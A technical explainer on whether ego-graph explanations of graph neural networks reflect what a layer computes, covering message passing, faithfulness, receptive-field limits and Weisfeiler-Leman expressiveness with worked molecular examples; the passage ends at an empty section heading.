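# Do ego-graph explanations of graph neural networks show what a layer computes?

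## Ego-graphs, subgraph explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Each node usually has a short list of numbers called its features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features record each atom's element. In a network of online reviews, each review is a node, and an edge may join two reviews of the same product or by the same reviewer. Researchers train GNNs to predict whether a compound is likely to cause mutations, or which reviews are fake.

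The trained network returns a prediction without a reason. Explanation methods try to supply one, mostly by marking a small part of the input graph, such as a ring of atoms or a cluster of five reviews, as the part that mattered. Some also present such a part as what a particular layer detects. We need to know what a layer does to judge that kind of claim.

### Message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. Every node starts with its features as its vector. In each layer, every node gathers the vectors of its neighbours, combines them and uses the result to update its own. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out the scheme in general terms and fitted at least eight existing models into it. In the notation of Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, one layer is

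$$h_u^{\ell} = \mathrm{update}\left(h_u^{\ell-1},\ \mathrm{aggr}\left(\{\{h_v^{\ell-1} : v \in N(u)\}\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_u^{\ell}$ is the embedding of node $u$, the vector that the network holds for it after layer $\ell$, and $h_u^{0}$ is the node's features. $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours. The double braces mark an unordered collection that keeps repeats, since a node's neighbours come in no particular order. The function aggr reduces that collection to one vector, for instance by summing or averaging. The function update, whose weights the network learns in training, combines the result with the node's previous embedding.

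We can do this by hand on a small molecule, cyclopropyl methyl ether, leaving out the hydrogen atoms. Three carbons, A, B and C, form a ring. C is also bonded to an oxygen, D, which is bonded to a last carbon, E. Each carbon has the features (1, 0) and the oxygen has (0, 1). We use a simple summing layer, similar to those that *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) analyses. It adds up the feature vectors of a node and its neighbours, applies the learned weights, and replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose the weights turn the sum (s, t) into (s − t, t).

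For C, the sum over A, B, C and D is (3, 1), which the weights map to an embedding of (2, 1) after one layer. For A, the sum over A, B and C is (3, 0), which the weights leave unchanged. We then apply the same layer again, though a real network would have different weights for the second layer. The sum for A is now (3, 0) from A itself, plus (3, 0) from B and (2, 1) from C, which gives (8, 1), and the weights map this to (7, 1).

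| Node | Element | Features | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | carbon | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (7, 1) |
| B | carbon | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (7, 1) |
| C | carbon | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (7, 2) |
| D | oxygen | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| E | carbon | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

A's second number was 0 after the first layer and is 1 after the second, because the oxygen is two bonds away from A and its features took two layers to reach A through C. Atom E is three bonds away, so it has not yet affected A.

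In node classification, the network then turns each node's final embedding into a label for that node, such as "fraud" or "benign" for a review. Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, so the network first needs a readout, a step that combines all node embeddings into one vector. If the readout is a sum, the ether's vector is (21, 9). Some networks also read out earlier layers. The design in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) concatenates the readouts of every layer, so an early embedding affects the output directly as well as through later layers.

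The ego-graph of radius $\ell$ around a node consists of the node itself, all nodes within $\ell$ edges of it, and all edges among those nodes. The ego-graph of radius 1 around A is the ring, including the bond B–C. Radius 2 adds the oxygen and its bond to C, and radius 3 covers the whole molecule. Features travel one edge per layer, so the ego-graph whose radius equals the number of layers applied so far is the natural place to look for what shaped an embedding.

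### How methods find an explanation subgraph

An explanation subgraph is the part of the input graph that an explanation method identifies as responsible for an output. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest and most influential of these methods, builds on the observation that a network's prediction at a node depends only on the messages that reach it, so the explanation must lie within the part of the graph those messages travel through. The number of candidate subgraphs still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood, and the main families of methods differ in how they choose among them.

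GNNExplainer learns a mask that gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights so that the network keeps its prediction on as little of the graph as possible, then returns the edges whose weights stay high. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which searches for an explanation by pruning nodes step by step. It scores each remaining piece by how much it adds to the prediction when combined with various sets of surrounding nodes, and returns the connected piece with the highest score. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if an edge's weight changed slightly.

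*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIDE-GNN, which mines the hidden layers instead. It looks for sets of embedding components that are positive together in graphs of one predicted class, then for subgraphs that recur in the ego-graphs around the nodes where this happens. The radius of those ego-graphs equals the layer number, so they are, in the paper's words, "not going beyond what the model can actually capture at this layer".

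The radius is a sensible upper limit, because the layer cannot have captured a subgraph that extends beyond it. But a lot fits inside the radius, and the limit does not show which part the network uses.

### Visible, associated, used

Three claims about a subgraph are easy to confuse. The first is that it can affect the layer, meaning that a change to the subgraph can change an embedding at that layer. The second is that the subgraph is correlated with the layer's activity or with the prediction. For example, it may appear more often around nodes where certain components are positive, or in graphs that the network puts in a certain class. The third, which is usually the one people want to establish, is that the model uses the subgraph. This means that the network computes its output from the input by way of the subgraph, and that changing the subgraph would change the output for at least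 some inputs.

The ether can show a structure that is visible to the layer and correlates perfectly with the prediction, but that the model does not use. Suppose a classifier on top of the readout uses only the second number and outputs "active" whenever it is above zero. With the weights above, that happens exactly when the molecule contains oxygen, so the model is an oxygen detector. Suppose also that, in some chemist's collection, the molecules with oxygen are exactly those with a three-carbon ring.

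The second layer's output depends on the ring, since cutting the bond A–B lowers the first number of C's embedding from 7 to 5. In the collection, every "active" molecule has the ring and no "inactive" one does, so a method that looks for subgraphs common to the active molecules may well return it. But cutting the bond doesn't change the second number of any embedding, so the readout's second number is still 9 and the answer is still "active". The model would also call ethanol "active", though it has an oxygen and no ring. The collection contains nothing like ethanol, so counting subgraphs within it would not expose the mistake of attributing the answer to the ring.

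*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the network itself outputs the misleading subgraph. The paper is about self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor picks a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph. In its example, the graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the correct label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not, so the classifier only has to check the colour of the node it receives.

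Such a model is always right, yet its explanations never include a red or blue node. The classifier does use the green node, but only as a code for the label. Green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label. The model determines the label by counting, and the explanation leaves out the count.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its output. For graphs, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) take this to mean highlighting all the elements that are truly relevant to the prediction, and only those. The ring fails on both counts because it includes bonds that make no difference to the prediction and omits the oxygen, which is relevant.

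Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, illustrates the difference with a text generator that accompanies a model and writes reasons for its decisions. The generator learns from explanations that people wrote, so its output will tend to sound right, but nothing in its training ties that output to what the model did.

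Plausible explanations of graph networks are easy to mistake for faithful ones because experts often know what a good answer looks like. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer picks out nitro groups in molecules, which is plausible because chemists associate nitro groups with mutations. But the explanation would look equally plausible if the model relied on some other feature that occurs alongside nitro groups in the data, so showing that the model uses the group requires testing how the model behaves when the group changes. Azzolin and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training self-explainable networks that output subgraphs very close to the ones people had defined as correct, but also relied on attributes that the subgraphs did not show.

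Faithfulness is harder to check than plausibility because, outside synthetic data, there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this reason and calls the evaluation of faithfulness an unsolved problem. Researchers therefore test explanations against the model's behaviour. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) took a node and slightly altered copies of it, and compared the network's output on each with its output when only the marked features and edges remained. The smaller the average difference, the more faithful the explanation. Across nine real-world datasets, edges picked at random scored about as well as the established methods, and sometimes better. The scores alone do not show whether the methods had found little or the measure failed to detect what they had found.

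### A layer's embedding or the final output

A subgraph may explain a node's embedding at layer $\ell$ or the model's output. These can require different subgraphs, even in the ether. A faithful explanation of C's embedding after layer 2 must include the bond A–B, because cutting it changes the embedding's first number from 7 to 5, but a faithful explanation of the output "active" must leave that bond out.

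Most methods try to explain the network's output. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the hidden layers to see what the network captures there. That is a reasonable goal, but the later paper on activation rules shifts from explaining the hidden layers to explaining the output when it treats the positive components of an embedding as corresponding to the part of the ego-graph that triggers the decision. In the ether, the embedding's first component is strongly positive at A, B and C, but the decision doesn't use it.

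*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly connects the two targets. It cuts the network off after layer $\ell$ and feeds that layer's embeddings directly into the original final classifier to get an early prediction. A subgraph counts as an explanation at layer $\ell$ only if the early and final predictions agree on the full graph, and either both stay the same when only the subgraph is kept or both change when its edges are removed. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adds a query interface to the same check. The check still explains only a prediction made from the layer's embeddings, not everything the embeddings contain.

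### Who relies on these explanations

*SliceGX* gives the example of a fraud analyst studying a network that labels a fake review correctly at layer 1 but as benign at layer 2, where many benign reviews two steps away begin to influence the label. An analyst who knows this can examine those reviews and that layer. If the subgraph is wrong, the analyst investigates the wrong reviews or repairs a part of the network that was working.

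In molecule screening, the mistake can also waste a chemist's effort. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested INSIDE-GNN on datasets that concern, among other things, possible activity against HIV and the tendency to cause mutations. A chemist may take the highlighted group as a hint about what to change in a compound. Anyone who believed the ring explanation above would work on opening the ring, and the model's prediction would not change. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also warn that users read everything inside a learned mask as responsible for the prediction, even a kind of node that is just as common outside it.

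A wrong explanation can also hide bias in decisions about people. Agarwal and colleagues name lending and criminal justice as areas that are adopting GNNs, and argue that if a model is biased against a protected group, its explanations should reveal the bias. The example of the green and violet nodes shows how an explanation could conceal it. If the model used a protected attribute instead of the red and blue counts, an auditor who read only the explanations would never find it. A lender could also mislead customers without rigging the network. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the same explanation can score as highly faithful on one measure and poorly on another, so a bank that certifies its own explanations and doesn't disclose the settings of its measure can lead customers to trust the explanations more than they should.

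## Working out what a layer can see

Before asking whether a layer uses a subgraph, we need to know whether the subgraph could have affected the layer. For INSIDE-GNN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues relied on the rule that the ego-graph's radius should equal the layer number.

The rule is correct for node features in an ordinary message-passing network but less accurate for edges. Some edges in an ego-graph send nothing to its centre. In the kind of network that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained, edges just outside the ego-graph also change the centre's embedding. Several common components remove the limit.

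### The proof and its assumptions

Let $B_\ell(u)$ be the set of nodes within $\ell$ edges of $u$, including $u$ itself. We claim that $h_u^{\ell}$, the embedding of $u$ after $\ell$ layers, depends only on the features of nodes in $B_\ell(u)$. We prove this by induction on $\ell$.

At layer 0, the embedding of $u$ is just its own features, and $B_0(u)$ contains only $u$. Now suppose the claim holds after $\ell$ layers for every node in the graph. The next layer computes $h_u^{\ell+1}$ from the embeddings of $u$ and its neighbours. The embedding of a neighbour $w$ depends only on features in $B_\ell(w)$, and any node within $\ell$ edges of $w$ is within $\ell+1$ edges of $u$, because getting from $u$ to $w$ takes one more edge. In symbols,

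$$\bigcup_{w \in B_1(u)} B_\ell(w) = B_{\ell+1}(u)$$

so $h_u^{\ell+1}$ depends only on features in $B_{\ell+1}(u)$, which is the claim for the next layer.

A network therefore needs at least $r$ layers to use information from $r$ edges away. *HOPPER* (2026) gives this as one reason deep GNNs are hard to train, since each extra edge of reach adds another nonlinear transformation.

Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, prove a general version under three assumptions. Messages must travel only along edges of the graph. The content and weight of each message must depend only on the two nodes at its ends and the features of the edge between them. The update at a node must use only that node's own vectors and the messages it has received.

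The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a layer sends no messages but multiplies each node's vector by the sum of all the embeddings in the graph. Every embedding then depends on every node, even though nothing travels along any edge. The same happens if an edge feature contains a statistic of the whole graph, such as the total of all node features, because that feature depends on every node and not just the two that the edge joins.

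Ordinary graph attention needs a slightly looser version of this assumption. It divides each neighbour's score by the total over all the receiving node's neighbours, so the weight of one message depends on the other neighbours too. Those neighbours are all one edge from the receiver, so the induction still works.

In a directed graph, we have to count distance in the direction messages travel. If the edges run $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3$, the features of $u_3$ reach $u_1$ after two layers, but those of $u_1$ never reach $u_3$, however many layers there are.

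### Edges that send nothing to the centre

The proof is about which nodes' features matter when the graph is fixed. An explanation subgraph usually includes edges too, so we also need to know which edges matter.

The three-carbon ring of the ether from the previous section shows the difference. Atoms B and C are both neighbours of A, so the ego-graph of radius 1 around A includes the bond B–C, and a search of that ego-graph can find a triangle. But if we cut B–C, A's embedding after layer 1 is still (3, 0), because the layer still adds up the same three feature vectors. After layer 2, cutting the bond changes A's embedding from (7, 1) to (5, 1).

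In a summing network, the last of $\ell$ layers uses only the edges at the centre. The layer before it uses the edges at the centre and its neighbours, and so on back to the first layer, which uses the edges of nodes up to $\ell-1$ steps away. An edge between two nodes that are both exactly $\ell$ steps away never carries a message that reaches the centre. He, Mishne and their co-authors define a target node's computation graph accordingly, as the edges that carry messages towards it at each layer. In the first layer of an $L$-layer network, only nodes within $L-1$ steps of the target appear as receivers.

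Rings with an odd number of nodes are the most likely to mislead. A ring of $2\ell+1$ nodes fits inside the ego-graph of radius $\ell$ around any of its members, but no message along the edge opposite that member reaches it within $\ell$ layers. This affects triangles at layer 1, five-node rings at layer 2 and seven-node rings at layer 3. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested INSIDE-GNN partly on artificial graphs that contain either a five-node ring or a "house", a square with a triangular roof. A search at layer 2 could return the whole five-node ring, although no message along its far edge has reached the central node by then.

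INSIDE-GNN's numerical descriptions of nodes have a similar problem. Besides subgraphs, it can describe the nodes that match an activation rule by their number of neighbours, the number of triangles they belong to and their betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths between other nodes run through a node. Counting triangles requires information about the edges between a node's neighbours, which doesn't reach the node at layer 1. Betweenness depends on paths across the whole graph, so layer 1 cannot compute it, though a description such as "nodes with high betweenness" may still fit the data well there. At most, the layer can respond to a local property that tends to accompany high betweenness.

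### Edges outside the ego-graph that change the result

The networks in their experiments are graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a widely used design that scales each message by the number of edges at both of its ends. One layer is

$$h_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\; h_w^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The edge weight $e_{w,v}$ is 1 in an unweighted graph. The degree $d_v$ is the number of edges at $v$, including one self-loop. A self-loop is an edge from a node to itself, through which the node keeps part of its own vector.

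The paper prints this formula with $h_v$ inside the sum instead of $h_w$. That must be a slip, because with $h_v$ no node would receive anything from its neighbours. The paper also defines the ego-graph by nodes "less than a distance $\ell$" from the centre. Taken literally, that leaves only the centre at layer 1, so the intended wording must be "at most".

The factor $d_w$ can depend on nodes outside the ego-graph. Suppose $v$ has a single neighbour $w$, and $w$ has three other neighbours. Counting self-loops, $v$ has degree 2 and $w$ has degree 5, so the weight of $w$'s message to $v$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316. The ego-graph of radius 1 around $v$ contains only $v$ and $w$. There, $w$ has degree 2, so the weight of its message rises to $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. With the same learned weights, the layer gives $v$ a different embedding because $w$'s features count 58% more than in the full graph.

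The distortion grows with the number of edges the cut removes. If $w$ were a review with 99 other neighbours, its weight in the update formula would rise about sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.5.

The other neighbours still affect $v$ at layer 1 only through their number, not their features, so the proof stands. In general, a GCN embedding after $\ell$ layers depends on the features and degrees of nodes within $\ell$ edges, and the degrees of the outermost nodes include edges to nodes $\ell+1$ edges away.

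The far edge of a triangle also has some effect on a GCN, through node degrees. Cutting the bond B–C in the ether lowers the degree of B from 3 to 2, which raises the weight of B's message to A from 0.333 to 0.408, so A's embedding changes at layer 1. But the bond affects this embedding only through the degrees of B and C. If we replaced it with a bond from B to a new atom and another from C to a second new atom, the molecule would no longer contain a triangle, but both degrees, and therefore A's embedding after layer 1, would be the same as before.

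Other designs weight messages differently. The weights in the table below come from Navuluru and colleagues' comparison of architectures, and the last column follows from those weights.

| Layer | Weight of $w$'s message to $v$ | Does the ego-graph of radius $\ell$, cut out, give the centre the same embedding after $\ell$ layers? |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, which sums | 1 | Yes |
| GraphSAGE with averaging | 1 divided by the number of $v$'s neighbours | Yes |
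| GAT, which uses attention | Score for $w$, divided by the total over $v$'s neighbours | Yes |
| GCN | $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$ | No, if a node $\ell$ away has edges that lead out of the ego-graph |

The first three work because the nodes that receive relevant messages are at most $\ell-1$ hops from the centre. All their neighbours are in the ego-graph, so a weight that depends only on the receiver's neighbourhood is the same as in the full graph. A GCN also needs the sender's degree, and a sender can be $\ell$ hops from the centre, where some of its neighbours may be outside the ego-graph.

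We can correct a GCN either by extracting the ego-graph of radius $\ell+1$, so that every node within $\ell$ edges of the center keeps all its edges, or by extracting the one of radius $\ell$ and taking the message weights from the full graph.

### How much a node inside the radius can matter

A node within the radius can affect the centre, but the effect may be very small. In image-recognition networks, a pixel's influence falls off as a squared exponential of its distance from the output. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) builds on that result in a similar analysis of graphs.

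Topping and co-authors (2022) derived a limit on this influence, which Navuluru and colleagues restate. Written for $\ell$ layers, it is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{\ell}}{\partial h_u^{0}} \right\| \le c^{\,\ell} \left(\hat{A}^{\ell}\right)_{vu}$$

The left side measures how much a small change to the features of $u$ can affect the embedding of $v$. On the right, $c$ limits how much one layer's learned functions can amplify a change. $\hat{A}$ is the table of GCN message weights between all pairs of nodes. The entry for $v$ and $u$ in $\hat{A}^\ell$ is the sum of the weights of all $\ell$-step routes from $u$ to $v$. If $u$ is more than $\ell$ edges away from $v$, there is no such route, so the entry is zero.

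For the small graph above, with two layers, the entry is 0.35 for $v$ itself, 0.22 for $w$ and 0.1 for each of $w$'s three other neighbours. Each outer node counts for less than half as much as $w$, but the three together count for more. In a dense graph, the number of nodes can grow quickly with distance, so the outermost nodes may matter a good deal together even when each matters little.

We can't tell from the limit what a trained network does. A node with a small entry can have only a little influence unless the learned weights are large, but a node with a large entry may also have little. A list of the nodes with the largest entries is therefore not an explanation, and it would be the same for an untrained network.

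In a small graph, the radius may not exclude any nodes. *Graph Condensation via Receptive Field Distribution Matching* (2022) points out that once the number of layers exceeds the diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, a node's ego-graph is the whole graph. For central nodes, fewer layers are enough. In nitrobenzene, a six-carbon ring with a nitro group attached, every non-hydrogen atom is within three bonds of the carbon that carries the nitro group. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained three-layer networks, so at the last layer that carbon's ego-graph would include all of those atoms.

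### Components that extend or remove the limit

Some networks take several message-passing steps in a single layer, so the ego-graph's radius should equal the number of steps, not the number of layers. APPNP reaches $K$ edges in one pass. ChebNet combines powers of a matrix derived from the graph, up to the power $K-1$, so one layer reaches $K-1$ edges. It also divides by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which depends on the whole graph unless the implementation replaces it with a constant.

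Graph rewiring adds or removes edges before or during message passing, usually to help information get past bottlenecks. The limit then applies to the rewired graph. Two atoms ten bonds apart in the molecule may be direct neighbours in the graph the network uses.

A virtual node is an extra node with an edge to every other node. It connects any two nodes in two steps, so after layer 2 every embedding can depend on the whole graph. The limit usually still holds at layer 1, because the virtual node has no information from other nodes to pass on yet. Graph transformers use global attention, in which every node can receive a message from every other node, so the limit disappears in a single layer.

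It isn't always obvious whether a network contains such a component. Azzolin and colleagues list six entries for popular GNNs that have built-in explanations or aim to generalise to new kinds of data. Four of the six come in two versions, one with only local aggregation and one with non-local aggregation, and the developers choose between them by cross-validation, which means trying both on held-out data. In those cases, we can't tell from the architecture's name whether the limit holds.

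Positional encodings are extra node features that describe where a node sits in the graph. They commonly come from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges. Each eigenvector depends on the whole graph, so cutting a distant edge can change the feature of every node. The proof still holds, since an embedding depends only on the initial vectors of nodes within the radius, but those vectors already contain information from further away. Any other feature calculated from the whole graph, such as betweenness, causes the same problem.

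Encodings based on random walks extend the limit but don't remove it. For each $k$ up to a maximum $K$, they record the probability that a walk along random edges is back at its starting node after $k$ steps. With $K = 8$, a walk that returns to its start can get at most four edges away. Two layers add two more, so the shape of the graph up to six edges away can affect the embedding. As in a GCN, the embedding also depends on the degrees of the furthest nodes, and so on the number of edges leading out from them.

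Normalisation rescales embeddings to make training more stable. Some versions use averages over all nodes in the graph. GraphNorm subtracts a learned share of the graph's average, and PairNorm rescales the embeddings so that the total distance between them stays at a set value. As an example, we can subtract the full average from the ether's embeddings after layer 1. The first numbers are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with an average of 1.8, so A's goes from 3 to 1.2. If atom E were an oxygen instead of a carbon, the first numbers would be 3, 3, 2, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.6, and A's would go from 3 to 1.4. Changing atom E therefore changes A's embedding at layer 1, even though E is three bonds away.

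Batch normalisation, the most familiar version, takes averages over the current batch during training, so one graph can affect the embeddings of another. A trained network normally uses stored averages instead. These are constants, so the operation treats each node separately and the limit holds.

Hierarchical pooling merges nodes into clusters or discards some between layers. One edge between clusters can represent a long path in the original graph. If the network keeps only the highest-scoring nodes, a distant node can also displace another by scoring higher. After a pooling step, you can therefore no longer work out a layer's radius in the original graph by counting layers.

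Skip connections don't enlarge the part of the graph that a node's vector depends on. They add the node's own earlier vector to its current one, and the earlier vector depends on a smaller part of that same region. This is true even if the connection goes back to the original features or combines every earlier layer.

On very large graphs, some systems save memory by randomly sampling neighbours at each layer, mostly during training but sometimes also at inference. The embedding then depends only on the sampled nodes, so a subgraph inside the radius may not affect it in a particular run.

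### Why a graph-level prediction has no such limit

Because of the readout, a prediction about a whole graph can depend on every node in it, however few layers the network has. A prediction about one node in an $L$-layer network with local aggregation can depend only on messages from within $L$ edges of that node. Azzolin and colleagues draw the same distinction.

The readout comes after message passing, so it does not change what any node's embedding can depend on. In the ether, A's embedding after layer 2 still contains nothing from atom E. But E's own embedding contributes (0, 2) to the readout's total of (21, 9), and the classifier receives only the total.

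This allows a network to respond to a combination that no ego-graph contains. If an oxygen replaces one atom in a long, unbranched carbon chain, well away from the ends, it adds 9 to the second number of the readout with the ether's weights and two layers. Two oxygens add 18, even if they are twenty bonds apart. A classifier that outputs "active" when the second number exceeds 12 would call the chain with two oxygens active and the chain with one inactive. The second oxygen causes the difference, but no ego-graph of radius 2 contains both oxygens. A search through ego-graphs would find a single oxygen in its surroundings, which also occurs in the inactive chain.

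When we explain a graph-level prediction, the radius limits the individual pieces of evidence but not how the network combines them. Similarly, in node classification, a subgraph found at layer 1 has to lie within one edge of the node, but in a three-layer network the node's label can depend on anything within three edges.

### Checking the limit on a trained network

Reading the code for all these components is slow, and it is easy to miss a feature calculated before the data reached the network. Running the network a few times can test the limit directly.

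1. Switch the network to the mode it uses for predictions, with sampling and any random dropping of values or edges turned off. Choose a node and a layer, count the message-passing steps up to that layer, and record the node's embedding.
2. Replace the features of every node beyond that number of steps with features from other nodes in the dataset, and leave the edges alone. The embedding should stay the same apart from rounding error. Repeat this with several replacements, because ReLU can turn a real effect into zero for one particular input.
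3. Go back to the raw data and delete edges whose two ends both lie outside the radius. Rerun all the preparation steps, including any positional encodings, before running the network. The embedding should again stay the same.
4. Change the features of a node inside the radius and confirm that the embedding can change. Otherwise the earlier results may only mean that we recorded the wrong node, or a layer that gives the same output for almost any input.
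5. Cut out the ego-graph, run the network on it alone, and compare the centre's embedding with the original.

If the embedding changes at step 2, something inside the network connects distant nodes, such as global attention or normalisation across the graph. If it changes only at step 3, the likely cause is a feature calculated from the whole graph, or rewiring that depends on the graph's shape. If it changes at neither step but still differs at step 5, the usual reason in a GCN is that cutting has changed the degrees at the boundary. We can confirm this by cutting one hop further out, which should remove the difference. If the difference remains, the size or shape of the graph is affecting the embedding some other way, for instance through an average over all nodes that the changes in steps 2 and 3 happened to leave the same.

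In the ether, turning atom E into an oxygen leaves A's embedding after layer 2 at (7, 1), as expected. Keeping only the ego-graph of radius 2 around A, which removes E, also leaves it at (7, 1). But the embedding of the boundary oxygen D changes from (0, 3) to (0, 2), because D has lost a neighbour. The comparison in step 5 is therefore valid only for the centre. A readout over the ego-graph would mix the centre's correct embedding with incorrect ones from the boundary, so we can't treat its prediction as the network's output for that part of the original graph.

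## Finding which structures inside the radius the layer can tell apart

The radius limits which nodes can affect an embedding, but a layer may not be able to tell apart all the structures those nodes can form. For example, a message-passing network may give the centres of two ego-graphs the same embedding, whatever its weights, even though only one of the ego-graphs contains a triangle.

### The computation tree

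In each layer, a node receives vectors from its neighbours, and those vectors contain what the neighbours received one layer earlier. Tracing the messages back from a node over $\ell$ layers gives a tree, called the computation tree. The node is at the root, its neighbours are in the first row, and their neighbours, including the node itself, are in the second. One graph node can appear in the tree many times. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, describe $k$ rounds of message passing as using the subtrees of height $k$ rooted at every node.

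We can compare a ring of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, with two separate triangles, one of which has the nodes P, Q and R. All nodes have the same features.

| Row of the tree | Starting from P in a triangle | Starting from 1 in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, R | 2, 6 |
| 2 | P, R (from Q); P, Q (from R) | 1, 3 (from 2); 1, 5 (from 6) |
| 3 | Eight entries, drawn from P, Q and R | Eight entries, drawn from 2, 4 and 6 |

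The messages contain features but not names. Without the names, both trees are the same at every depth. All entries have the same features, and each has two entries below it because every node in both graphs has two neighbours. The update also uses the node's own previous vector, which adds the same extra branch to both trees.

The ego-graphs already differ at radius 1, where P's is a triangle and node 1's is a path of three nodes. At radius 3, the ring's ego-graph contains six nodes and the triangle's still contains three. But if every node starts with the value 1 and each layer adds a node's value to its neighbours' values, every node in both graphs has 3 after the first layer, 9 after the second and 27 after the third. Both graphs have six nodes, so a readout can't separate them either.

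The same thing happens with real molecules. We can turn two copies of cyclopropyl methyl ether, the five-atom molecule from the earlier sections, into a different compound, 1,4-dimethoxycyclohexane. If we remove the A–B bond from each copy and join each A to the B of the other copy, the two three-carbon rings become one six-carbon ring with the oxygens on opposite sides. Every atom still has the same kinds of neighbours, so every embedding stays the same. Atom A still has (7, 1) after layer 2. A network that averages the embeddings in its readout gets (4.2, 1.8) for both compounds and must give them the same prediction. A network that sums them gets twice the total for the larger molecule, but only because it has twice as many atoms.

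We should therefore be careful with an explanation that attributes the ether's prediction to its three-membered ring. The earlier result that cutting the bond A–B changes some embeddings shows that they depend on the bond. It doesn't show that they depend on the ring closing after three atoms.

### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, also called the Weisfeiler-Leman test, is a procedure from 1968 for telling graphs apart. It starts by giving nodes with the same features the same colour. In every round, each node then gets a new colour that depends on its old colour and its neighbours' old colours:

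$$c_v^{t} = \mathrm{HASH}\left(c_v^{t-1},\ \{\{c_u^{t-1} : u \in N(v)\}\}\right)$$

HASH gives each combination a different colour. The procedure stops when a round doesn't increase the number of colours, which takes at most as many rounds as there are nodes.

Like a round of colouring, a message-passing layer updates each node using only the node's own vector and the unordered collection of its neighbours' vectors. So if two nodes have the same colour after $\ell$ rounds, they have the same embedding after $\ell$ layers. The proof is again by induction. Two nodes with the same colour after $\ell$ rounds had the same colour and the same collection of neighbouring colours after $\ell-1$ rounds, so layer $\ell$ receives the same inputs at both nodes and returns the same output.

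The result limits what any choice of weights can achieve, and a particular network may do worse. The network proposed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* can match colour refinement on any graph. *Let's Agree to Degree* (Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez, 2020) shows that GCNs differ from colour refinement in two ways. A GCN uses node degrees in its message weights from the first layer, whereas colour refinement needs one round to find them, so a GCN may be one round ahead. The usual GCN also can't reproduce colour refinement in full, because it treats a node's own vector much like a neighbour's. Adding one learned number that sets the balance between the two fixes this.

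*Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) restates the limit in terms of logic. Standard networks separate the same nodes as graded modal logic, a language whose statements combine a node's features with claims of the form "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy this". For example, the logic can express "at least two neighbours have at least three neighbours", and some network can compute it. The logic cannot express "the node lies on a triangle", because that requires checking that a three-step walk ends where it began, and the language has no way to name the starting node. The paper gives two nodes that no standard network can separate, although only one lies on a triangle.

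Its proposed network gets around this by marking one node at a time and running message passing on the marked graph. If the mark can return to the node in exactly three steps, the node is on a triangle. The random-walk encodings from the previous section also supply the missing information, since a three-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/4 in a triangle and never in a six-node ring. For networks with features like these, colour refinement has to start from the enriched features, and it may then separate many more nodes.

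### What a standard network can't count

The example of the ring and the triangles extends to rings of any length. A ring of $2m$ nodes and two separate rings of $m$ nodes have the same computation trees for every $m \ge 3$. So no standard network can count rings of a given length in every graph, or tell in every graph whether a node lies on one.

A standard network can count a node's neighbours, and from that count, $d$, it can calculate the number of pairs of neighbours, $d(d-1)/2$. But it can't determine in general how many of those pairs have an edge between them. Each node's two neighbours are connected in the triangles but not in the six-node ring. The network therefore can't detect unconnected pairs of neighbours any more than connected ones.

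These limits matter in chemistry. Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues point out in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025) that predicting properties such as solubility or HIV inhibition can depend on counting substructures of fewer than seven atoms, which include the common rings. A standard network can still do well on such tasks if the elements and degrees of the atoms reveal the rings in the molecules it gets. The impossibility results are about all graphs, so they need not hold for the graphs in a particular dataset.

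### The house floor in BA2

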